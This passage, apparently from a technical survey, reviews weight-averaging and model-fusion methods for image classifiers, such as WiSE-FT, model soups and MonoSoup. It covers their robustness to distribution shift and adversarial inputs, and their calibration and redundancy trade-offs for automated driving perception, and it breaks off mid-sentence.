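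Plain weight averaging was less accurate than an ensemble in nine of the ten comparisons, by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all ten. The largest gap was in recognising organs on CT images, where the fused network scored 66.93% and the ensemble 69.87%. On four collections of ordinary photographs and drawings, the fused network was more accurate in five of eight comparisons. The published comparison doesn't include single networks, so it can't show whether the fused network improved on the networks it was made from. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) also reports mixed results from averaging fine-tuned networks that differ in one training setting.

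Ambekar and colleagues propose choosing new coefficients for each batch of images, with larger coefficients for parents that are more confident on that batch. They measure confidence by entropy, which is lower when a network spreads its probabilities less evenly over the classes, and make the coefficients proportional to 1/entropy. If two parents have average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6, their coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. They give the final layer separate coefficients because its weights differ most between parents.

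This method was more accurate than both plain averaging and the ensemble on all five medical collections. However, it must run every parent on each batch to measure the entropies, then run the fused network, so it needs more computation than an ensemble and loses the main advantage of fusion for a car. It also gives the largest share to the most confident parent, which is risky in unfamiliar conditions, where a network can be confident and wrong. Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on entropy as a limitation.

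## Changed conditions and adversarial inputs

Fusion often helps image classifiers when the test images look different from the training images. The best evidence comes from averaging copies of one large pretrained network that researchers fine-tuned separately. The average usually classifies sketches, paintings and unusual photographs more accurately than a typical copy does, and higher accuracy on ordinary images doesn't account for the gain. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the average is compared with the copy that is most accurate on the new images, and some of the largest published gains depend on having images of the new kind in advance.

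Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. Weight averaging can combine networks trained to resist them, but there is no good evidence that averaging ordinary networks produces a resistant one.

### What fine-tuning loses

Most of this research uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, one compares it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the best match. This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no training examples for the classes in question. (For the fusion methods in the previous sections, "zero-shot" meant without training after fusion.)

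Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate elsewhere. The usual test sets for this contain ImageNet classes in other forms:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original test images.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

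*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) gives accuracies in percent for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP:

| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.9 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.3 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| ObjectNet | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Average of the five shifts | 48.7 | 44.2 |

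Fine-tuning improved performance on ImageNet by 12.5 points but reduced it by 4.5 points on average under distribution shift. It also improved performance on ImageNet-V2, the shifted dataset most like the training data, so a developer who tested only on those two datasets would miss the drop.

### WiSE-FT

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging the network from before fine-tuning with the network from after it. Their method, WiSE-FT, has two steps:

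1. Fine-tune the zero-shot network in the usual way.
2. Calculate fused = alpha × fine-tuned + (1 − alpha) × zero-shot.

One parent is the shared start itself, so the formula simply keeps a fraction alpha of the task vector.

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, which is linear, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the outputs. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the scores can differ, but Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two networks' weights.

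On the five ImageNet shifts, WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, and it gained 1.6 points on ImageNet. Under shift, it was 1 to 9 points more accurate than the zero-shot network, the more robust of the two networks it fuses, so it outperformed both.

The researchers also tested six other shifts at alpha = 0.5. Compared with the fine-tuned network, fusion gained 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs from new places, 1.7 and 2.1 on two newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the original kind of data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

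Choosing alpha did not require any shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the new conditions, and found it close to the best value in many experiments. Later users have sometimes selected alpha on ordinary validation data. For Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) tried only 0, 0.5 and 1. Values of 0 and 1 give the two original networks, so the paper compared only one mixture with them.

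Fixing alpha also makes fine-tuning less risky. In the WiSE-FT experiments, small changes in the training settings could have a large effect on accuracy under shift, and accuracy on the target data did not indicate which settings were best.

### Model soups

A developer who tries many training settings normally keeps the best network and discards the others. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the networks' weights. Its uniform recipe fine-tunes one pretrained network many times with different settings and gives each resulting network an equal share in the average. DiWA, described earlier, does much the same.

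The greedy recipe leaves out networks that do harm:

1. Sort the fine-tuned networks by accuracy on held-out validation images.
2. Start the soup with the best one.
3. Average the next network with those already in the soup.
4. Keep it if validation accuracy does not fall, and remove it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every network has had its turn.

Suppose the best network scores 80.0% on the validation images. Adding the second raises the score to 80.4%, so it stays in the soup. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.1%, so it is left out. Adding the fourth instead raises the score to 80.5%, and the soup is now the equal average of the first, second and fourth networks. By construction, a greedy soup is at least as accurate as the best single network on the validation images, but this guarantee does not extend to other images.

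In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times and held back about 2% of the training images for validation. The greedy soup included five of the 72 networks.

| Accuracy in percent | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Ensemble of all networks | 81.19 | 50.77 |
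| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second best on ImageNet | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The greedy soup was more accurate than the best single network both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The uniform soup was the most accurate under shift, but scored 0.41 points lower than the best single network on ImageNet. Averaging a soup with the zero-shot network, as in WiSE-FT, further increased accuracy under shift.

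A second experiment started from ViT-G, a much larger network pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup used 14 of 58 fine-tuned networks and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022, and 85.02% under distribution shift. The single network that did best on the validation images scored 90.72% and 84.38%. On ObjectNet, one of the single networks scored 79.03%, higher than the soup's 78.52%, but a developer could have identified that network only from the ObjectNet test results.

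Soups have limits that fit the earlier account of distance between parents. Networks fine-tuned at high learning rates often had a loss barrier between them. The uniform soup beat the best single network only when all its members were accurate. Gains were smaller after pretraining on a less varied image collection. In text classification, greedy soups improved on the best single network by 0 to 0.8 points.

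### When a soup beats an ensemble

Ensembles did better on ImageNet, while soups often did better under shift. Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup and an ensemble of two parents:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½ alpha(1 − alpha) × (disagreement − curvature)

Curvature is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between the parents. It is positive where the loss dips between them, which favours the soup. Disagreement measures how unevenly the parents' logits differ from class to class, giving most weight to the classes with high probability under the soup. It always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the parents are similar or the soup is very confident.

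The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate. It does not explain why soups should have an advantage on shifted images, because both of its terms can change when the images change.

### Does better ordinary accuracy explain the gains?

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too. A gain under shift might therefore be a side effect of better ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate the two, and the WiSE-FT study defines it as

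effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

where β is a curve fitted to many networks that trained only on the ordinary data. It gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a network's ordinary accuracy. If networks with 80% on ImageNet typically reach 45% on shifted images, a network with 80% and 52% has an effective robustness of 7 points.

Two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy have the same expected accuracy under shift, so one can compare their effective robustness without knowing the curve. The uniform soup and the second-best single network differ by 0.08 points on ImageNet but by 7.58 points under shift. ImageNet accuracy explains almost none of that difference, although this network may have been unusually fragile. The best single network is a stricter comparison. The uniform soup is less accurate than the best single network on ImageNet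 but 3.62 points more accurate under shift, so its advantage in effective robustness is at least 3.62 points, provided that the curve rises with ImageNet accuracy.

The greedy soup gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 under shift. Even if each point gained on ImageNet normally brought two points under shift, the ImageNet gain would explain less than half of the gain under shift. For ViT-G, the gains are only 0.22 and 0.64 points, too small to rule out this explanation without the curve relating the two accuracies.

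So the objection fails for the CLIP results. But zero-shot CLIP already lies far above the curve because its pretraining covered many kinds of images, and fusion after fine-tuning largely preserves this advantage. A network with narrower pretraining has less robustness to preserve, which may be one reason Sämann and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains in bad weather when they fused networks trained from different random seeds.

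### MonoSoup

The greatest cost of a soup is training its members. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, try to obtain the same benefit from one fine-tuned network and its pretrained start. Their method, MonoSoup, treats strong and weak parts of the fine-tuning update differently. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. For each layer:

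1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and decompose the difference.
2. Put the strongest patterns into a "high" part and the rest into a "low" part. One version of the method puts the cutoff where the high part reaches 80% of the sum of squared singular values. The other calculates the cutoff from how evenly the singular values are spread.
3. Calculate ρ, the square of the largest singular value in the low part divided by the largest overall.
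4. Calculate c, the length of the low part divided by the length of the whole update.
5. Set λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low.
6. The new weights are pretrained + λ_high × high part + λ_low × low part.

For singular values of 8, 4 and 1, the squares are 64, 16 and 1, which sum to 81. The first pattern covers 79% of the total and the first two cover 99%, so the low part contains only the third. Then ρ = 1/64 and c = 1/9, which gives λ_low = 1/8 and λ_high = 7/8, so the method keeps most of the strong changes and an eighth of the weak one.

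MonoSoup calculates two coefficients per layer, one for each part of the update, without using any data. WiSE-FT is the special case in which both coefficients equal alpha in every layer. In the ImageNet experiments, removing the weak patterns altogether lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

The researchers applied MonoSoup to 70 of the CLIP networks from the soup experiments and reported details for four. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy under shift, both in percent.

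| Fine-tuned network | Before | WiSE-FT | MonoSoup, 80% cutoff | MonoSoup, automatic cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38 / 47.96 | 78.73 / 49.12 | 80.03 / 49.95 | 80.34 / 48.94 |
| Best under shift | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.12 / 51.54 | 78.29 / 51.60 | 78.21 / 50.91 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99 / 38.64 | 78.00 / 45.75 | 77.76 / 46.54 | 77.38 / 45.22 |
| Worst under shift | 76.53 / 36.71 | 77.11 / 45.2 | 78.55 / 44.21 | 78.03 / 42.78 |

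MonoSoup improved accuracy under shift in every row, with the largest gains for weak networks. This confirms the main claim of WiSE-FT, that moving part of the way back towards the pretrained weights restores robustness. The evidence that one network can replace a soup is weaker. Under shift, the uniform soup reached 51.4% and the greedy soup 50.7%. MonoSoup scored below both when it started from the network that was best on ImageNet. It beat them only when it started from the network that was best under shift, and a developer needs shifted test images to identify that network.

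The single network that did best under shift scored 50.67% before any editing, about the same as the greedy soup. So the greedy soup beat the network a developer would have picked from ordinary data, but it did not clearly beat the best one available.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues selected WiSE-FT's alpha by accuracy on the shifted test sets, which gave it an advantage in the comparison with the automatic version of MonoSoup. WiSE-FT did better under shift in all four rows, while MonoSoup did better on ImageNet in three of them.

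MonoSoup took about three seconds for CLIP ViT-B/32, while the researchers estimate that training ten soup members takes 150 minutes. The method also worked outside image recognition. Fine-tuning a small language model on English mathematics lowered its average score on mathematics questions in eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup then raised it to 33.8%.

### Pairs that should not be fused

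Before editing networks individually, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a method called Model Stock to fuse all 2,415 possible pairs of the 70 networks. For each layer, Model Stock multiplies the average of the two task vectors by 2c/(1 + c) and adds the result to the pretrained weights. Here c is now the cosine similarity of the task vectors. At c = 0.5 the method keeps two thirds of the average update, and at c = 0 it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

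Many fused networks were less accurate than their better parent on both ordinary and shifted images. In the worst case, parents with 76.2% and 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet produced a fused network with 13.2%. Another pair, with 78.7% and 80.3%, produced one with 30.4%. The parents in each pair had started from the same weights and been trained on the same task, so a shared starting point is not enough to prevent these losses.

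Pairs with well-aligned task vectors did better. In the soup study, the benefit of averaging instead grew with the angle between the task vectors, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wortsman and colleagues left out the highest learning rates and measured the gain over the parents' average performance, while the later study included all the training settings and compared each result with the better parent. Both findings fit the middle range of distances described earlier.

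### Soups without labels

Networks whose weights are averaged normally differ because they were trained in different ways on labelled images. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, add variety with unlabelled images. In one experiment, they first train several copies of a pretrained network on self-supervised tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then fine-tune each copy on labelled ImageNet images and average the copies' weights.

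The 16 parent networks covered every combination of four self-supervised methods and four learning rates. The test sets included ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to photographs, and LAION-C, which adds other kinds of corruption.

| Accuracy in percent | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup, labelled training only | 79.12 | 30.91 | 22.05 |
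| Best single parent with self-supervised stage | 79.18 | 28.55 | 18.67 |
| Uniform soup with self-supervised stage | 79.09 | 32.34 | 22.92 |
| Ensemble with self-supervised stage | 80.49 | 31.41 | 20.82 |

The uniform soup with the self-supervised stage was 3.79 points more accurate on ImageNet-C than the single parent that did best on ordinary images, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal. This supports the conclusion about effective robustness with a different pretrained network and other shifts. The ensemble was again more accurate than the soup on ordinary images and less accurate on corrupted ones.

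Accuracy rose much more when the self-supervised stage used unlabelled corrupted images. The researchers trained on half of the corrupted test images and tested on the other half. Accuracy reached 35.72% on ImageNet-C and, in a separate run, 29.48% on LAION-C. Most of the gain came from seeing the corruptions in advance, since a soup whose members all shared one self-supervised run on the corrupted images already reached 35.09% and 27.43%. For a car, this approach could use unlabelled recordings of snow or fog, but it would help less in conditions that nobody had recorded.

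Fusion did not always beat the best single network. In tests on small versions of 21 other image datasets, the uniform soup with self-supervised training was 65.6% accurate on clean images, compared with 66.4% for the best single network. The soup's average accuracy over clean images and 15 kinds of corruption was higher, at 35.1% compared with 33.2%. The self-supervised stage also made soups slightly worse on noisy images.

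### Soup-Adapters

An adapter is a small network that adjusts the features from a large frozen network. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) trains several adapters on a few labelled images per class and averages their outputs. He then places their hidden units side by side in one wider adapter, which gives exactly the same output as the average.

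This method avoids the approximation in premise 3, since the result is a true ensemble of the adapters. The method isn't weight fusion in the sense used here, because the combined adapter grows with each member. The extra memory and computation are usually small compared with what the frozen network needs.

With CLIP ViT-B/32, four images per class and six adapters, the results were:

| Accuracy in percent | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
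|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.50 | 55.96 | 42.33 | 31.55 | 69.35 |
| Average single adapter | 64.66 | 56.53 | 41.19 | 29.71 | 66.97 |
| Soup-Adapter | 65.89 | 57.58 | 42.24 | 30.32 | 68.08 |

The Soup-Adapter beat the average adapter everywhere, but on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R it recovered only part of the accuracy lost through adaptation. It scored below zero-shot CLIP on both sets for all four CLIP sizes in the study, so leaving the network unadapted would have worked best on those images.

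The method reduces the need for tuning, which helps when there are too few labelled images for a validation set. Roschkowski found that the combined adapter was usually about as accurate on ordinary images as the best individual adapters, even when training settings varied widely across the individual adapters.

### Searching with images from the new conditions

Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, choose the mixture by testing it on shifted images. A barycentre is simply an average of several points, here of several networks' weights. Their search starts from a pretrained CLIP and two fine-tuned copies:

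1. Average the two fine-tuned networks to get a third candidate.
2. Move each candidate towards or away from the pretrained weights by 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the distance between them.
3. Test each new position on validation images and replace the candidate if accuracy improves.
4. Average the three resulting candidates to get a fourth.
5. Repeat the search with steps of 1 to 4%, and keep the best network.

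The labeled validation images are either ordinary ImageNet images or 20% of one shifted dataset. The other 80% of that dataset is used for testing. The last column averages results on only ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so it isn't comparable with the five-set averages above.

| Accuracy in percent | Validation images | ImageNet | Average of three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | 63.34 | 47.24 |
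| Better fine-tuned network | none | 78.40 | 41.86 |
| Equal average of the two | none | 78.97 | 43.58 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.67 | 48.85 |
| Search | ImageNet | 79.46 | 47.49 |
| Search | ImageNet-A | 76.35 | 51.83 |
| Search | ImageNet-R | 71.31 | 51.36 |
| Search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.21 | 51.91 |

When the search was guided by ordinary images, it did slightly worse than Model Stock, which uses no validation images. Its advantage came entirely from using labelled shifted data, but the gain carried over to shifts not used in the search. For example, the network selected on sketches scored 35.71% on ImageNet-A, compared with 32.39% for Model Stock.

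Despite this gain, the mixture selected on ImageNet-R scored more than eight points lower on ImageNet than Model Stock. A developer could limit this loss by rejecting every mixture whose ordinary accuracy falls below a fixed value.

Buades and Lisani don't compare their method with WiSE-FT using the same shifted validation images. WiSE-FT also moves a fine-tuned network towards its pretrained weights, so a simple search over alpha might have achieved much of the improvement.

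### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has designed to cause an error. For an image x with the correct class y, it is a change δ such that the network assigns x + δ to a class other than y, while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. The definition depends on how one measures size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
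- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of 3.9 and an ℓ1 norm of about 1,505. Changing one value by 1 makes all three norms equal to 1. A network that withstands tiny changes to every value may therefore still fail when a single value changes a lot.

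Tests on sketches, corrupted photographs or ImageNet-A don't measure resistance to adversarial perturbations. The images in ImageNet-A are difficult, but nobody altered them to fool the network under test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues warn that MonoSoup's gains don't guarantee such resistance.

### Averaging classifiers that resist attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm searches for a perturbation that maximises the loss within the limit, then trains the network on the perturbed image. The result depends on the norm used in the search.

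Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, 2023) averaged classifiers that started from the same weights but had different adversarial training. When one parent is trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against ℓ2 perturbations, changing alpha trades resistance to one kind for resistance to the other. A developer can thus set the balance after training instead of training a new network for each one.

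Fuller and colleagues list networks trained against different attacks from a shared starting point among the known cases in which weight averaging works. By their criterion, averaging works if the mixture's accuracy is at least the weighted average of its parents' accuracies. This is a modest requirement for accuracy under attack. If one parent withstands a certain attack on 60% of images and the other on 20%, an equal mixture meets the criterion at 40%, well below the better parent. Such averaging is mainly useful when the type of attack is uncertain.

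"Seasoning" means choosing the coefficients. Fuller and colleagues describe building a range of mixtures, testing each on a few labelled images and keeping the best. When those images come from the new conditions, this method has the same limitation as the barycentric search, because the developer must already have examples of what the network will face.

### Averaging ordinary classifiers

A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates when fusion could protect networks without adversarial training. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and is correct if the sum is positive. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower this sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

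Suppose network A has weights (1, 0.5), network B has weights (1, −0.5), and the input is (1, 0). Both networks compute a sum of 1, which stays positive if each input value changes by less than 1/1.5 = 0.67. Their equal average has weights (1, 0), and its sum stays positive if each value changes by less than 1. The average is more robust because A and B depend on the second input value in opposite ways. If both had weights (1, 0.5), averaging would change nothing.

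Networks that start from the same weights probably share many weaknesses. Adversarial images designed for one network often cause errors in separately trained networks too. An attacker who obtains the fused weights can also design perturbations specifically for the fused network.

None of the experiments on distribution shift described above attacked a fusion of ordinary classifiers, so they provide no evidence that such a fusion resists adversarial inputs. A safety argument should not assume that it does. A proper test would attack the fused network and each parent under the same norm and limit, with new perturbations for each network. Reusing perturbations designed for a parent could make the fused network look safer than it is.

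## Confidence, disagreement and redundancy in a single fused network

A developer who runs several networks side by side can detect when they disagree and make the car slow down. Fusing the networks into one removes this warning, and better calibration doesn't reliably make up for the loss. A fused network also has no redundancy in the safety engineering sense. Fusion is still a good option where only one network can run in time, because an ordinary single network also lacks redundancy and a disagreement warning.

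### What disagreement adds

Suppose three networks process the same part of a street image and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for "pedestrian". An ensemble averages these to 0.63. It can also flag that one network disagrees sharply with the other two, so that the car can slow down. A network fused from the three gives one probability, which may not be 0.63 because averaging weights only approximates averaging predictions. It might be 0.9 or 0.2, and the output wouldn't show that the original networks disagreed.

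An average of 0.63 can also come from three networks that all give 0.63. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, use a standard formula that separates the two cases:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

In bits, the two cases look like this:

| Probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
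|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Each member's entropy reflects uncertainty in the data, as when a distant figure is blurred. Disagreement between members reflects uncertainty about the model, which is typically high where training data were scarce. A fused network gives only one entropy, which can't be separated into these two kinds of uncertainty. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a single network can learn to estimate data uncertainty, but that estimating model uncertainty requires an additional source of information.

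Disagreement between the networks is most useful when the majority is wrong. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the pedestrian is missed whether the system averages them, which gives 0.37, or takes a majority vote. A cautious system could still brake because one network gave 0.9, but it would also have more false alarms. If each network falsely reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and these errors never coincide, braking on any single report causes false alarms in 3% of empty scenes.

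### Networks that agree too much

Disagreement between networks is useful only if it occurs on difficult inputs. Vieira and colleagues found that it often doesn't when the data form a graph, such as a molecule or a road network. In older studies of image recognition, ensembles gave the correct answers roughly 20% more likelihood than single networks did, but for graph classification the improvement was below 1%. In a test of predicting traffic speeds, an ensemble of five networks scored worse on likelihood than a constant prediction, because its predicted uncertainty was low almost everywhere.

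Vieira and colleagues attribute this partly to graph networks smoothing information between neighbouring points, so the result doesn't apply directly to street images. But networks with a shared starting point also tend to make similar mistakes, so Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) warn in *Asymmetric Duos* that combining them in an ensemble helps less. Fusion therefore loses the least when the parent networks are similar enough to average well, because their disagreements would have produced fewer warnings anyway.

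### Calibration of soups and ensembles

Wortsman and colleagues compared the calibration of a model soup and an ensemble made from the same 20 fine-tuned networks, which differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble improved calibration, but the soup did not. They list this as one of the two main limitations of soups.

Soups and ensembles often have similar accuracy, but two networks can choose the same class for every image, and so have the same accuracy, while differing widely in confidence. Accuracy results therefore can't establish premise 3 for systems that act on confidence.

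The ensembles in the soup study averaged logits, which usually gives higher confidence than averaging probabilities. In the first pedestrian example, averaging logits gives 0.68 instead of 0.63. Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*. For an ensemble of five overconfident networks, averaging logits instead of probabilities raised the ECE from 3.0% to 7.4%. When the predictions were underconfident, it lowered the ECE, in one case from 12.0% to 5.4%. However, in a test with very noisy images, it raised the average confidence of wrong predictions from 51% to 95%. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical systems. If the networks in the soup study were overconfident, an ensemble that averaged probabilities might have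 had an even larger advantage over the soup.

In the street-scene experiments of Sämann and colleagues, by contrast, fused networks were better calibrated than ensembles in most conditions. The shrinkage of weights in layers without pretraining may explain this. This shrinkage would be much weaker in copies of CLIP that differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

Fusion can also improve calibration if one parent is already well calibrated. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) fuses pretrained language models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. This training tends to make models overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), a later study that uses the method for comparison, describes the fused models as often more accurate than both parents, with much of the lost calibration restored. The pretrained parent supplies the better calibration, which is missing when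 all the averaged networks are equally overconfident.

### When averaging makes networks too cautious

Ensembles don't always improve calibration either. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a post. Network A classifies it by shape and network B by movement. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and each gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated.

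The networks agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of objects. On these, the ensemble's confidence is 0.8, but its accuracy is 0.64/0.68 = 94%. When the networks disagree, the ensemble's confidence is 0.5, which is correct. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of 0.68 × (0.941 − 0.8) = 0.096, although its members have an ECE of zero.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove the general rule for two classes. They use a score that is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of two networks with probabilities p_A and p_B, their formula becomes

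score of the average = average score of the two networks − ½ × mean of (p_A − p_B)²

In the example, the probabilities differ by 0.6 on 32% of objects, so the score falls from 0 to −0.058. Averaging always lowers the score unless the networks give identical probabilities. This helps overconfident networks, which are common, and harms networks that are already calibrated or cautious. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) make the related argument that, for any number of classes, an ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. In the first pedestrian example, each network has a confidence of 0.9 in its own answer, while the ensemble has a confidence of 0.63.

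Some common training methods make a network's predictions less confident even before any averaging. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks this way on CIFAR-100, then switched off random units to obtain 20 different predictions for each image. Averaging these predictions raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.92% to 9.05%.

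### How temperature scaling changes the comparison

Temperature scaling can correct an underconfident ensemble as well as an overconfident one. In the example with shape and movement, dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which removes the calibration error.

The order of averaging and temperature scaling affects calibration. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the probabilities before choosing a single temperature on validation data, which could halve an ordinary ensemble's ECE when training sets were small. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found that calibrating each of four CIFAR-10 networks separately improved the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's ECE. Choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble improved calibration on image, tabular and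 text data, though often only modestly. On graph data, it could make calibration worse.

Developers should also calibrate after fusion because well-calibrated parent networks can produce a less accurate merged network than overconfident ones. *DisTaC* (2025) varied the parents' confidence by training them with softened labels, and the less confident the parents were, the less accurate the merged network was. The paper recommends leaving the parents as they are and applying temperature scaling to the merged network.

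A fair comparison would calibrate both the fused network and the ensemble on the same validation images. Scaling may not remove the whole difference between them. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), ensembling without scaling reduced ECE and errors more consistently across the datasets than scaling a single network did.

Scaling also applies the same correction to every input, so it can't single out the images on which the parents would have disagreed.

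### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network's usual confidence score is calculated as if every object belonged to one of the classes it was trained on. A network never trained on horses must still divide its probabilities among cars, pedestrians and its other classes when it is shown a horse. The street-scene study measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers on known classes, which is a different test from detecting objects outside those classes.

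The closest evidence on unfamiliar objects comes from other methods that try to save computation, such as SWAG, an extension of stochastic weight averaging. SWAG fits a probability distribution to the weights from the last part of a training run, then draws several networks from it and averages their predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes SWAG as well calibrated on familiar data but limited in detecting unfamiliar inputs, because all the sampled networks come from one region of low loss. Combining SWAG distributions from several independent runs closes much of the gap to full ensembles. A fused network also comes from one such region and provides only one prediction, so it is unlikely to detect unfamiliar inputs better than SWAG from a single run.

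BatchEnsemble saves computation by letting the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested it with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. Full ensembles separated familiar from unfamiliar images best, while BatchEnsemble behaved more like a single network.

In the same study, the strongest image corruptions reduced the full ensemble's accuracy from 95.2% to 57.5% and raised its ECE from 0.007 to 0.206. Its confidence was no longer trustworthy, but disagreement between its members rose almost fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.176, and a car could have used that rise as a warning.

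### Redundancy, voting and common causes

Safety engineers use redundancy to keep a system working when a part fails. They provide several channels, each able to do the job alone, and compare or combine their outputs. With three channels, a voter can follow the two that agree. If each channel has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 0.03%.

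It is difficult to make channels fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several at once, for example through a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause shared by all three, the probability that the vote fails quadruples to about 0.12%. Engineers therefore prefer channels with different designs, suppliers or sensors, so that fewer causes can affect all of them.

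A fused network is a single channel, however many parents it has, because it has one set of weights and normally runs on one processor. If a memory fault changes an important weight, there is no other output to compare with. The same is true if the network has a blind spot, whether it inherited this from its parents or acquired it through fusion.

An ensemble isn't automatically redundant either. The table compares what different arrangements can detect by comparing outputs.

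| Arrangement | Processor fault | Error in one network only | Error shared by all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fused network | No | No | No |
| Two copies of it on two processors | Yes | No | No |
| Several networks on one processor | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Diverse networks on separate processors | Yes | Yes | No, but such errors are rarer |

Two copies of a fused network should give the same output, so a difference suggests a hardware fault. Comparing them doesn't reveal recognition errors, because both copies make the same ones. Fusion itself doesn't provide redundancy. A developer can add it around the fused network, but this requires more hardware.

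### Voting and refusal in driving systems

Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, in *Model Fusion*, tested diverse networks for steering a car. Despite the title, they combined the networks' outputs and left their weights alone. They took three networks that different teams had designed for a public competition and gave each a weight inversely proportional to its past error:

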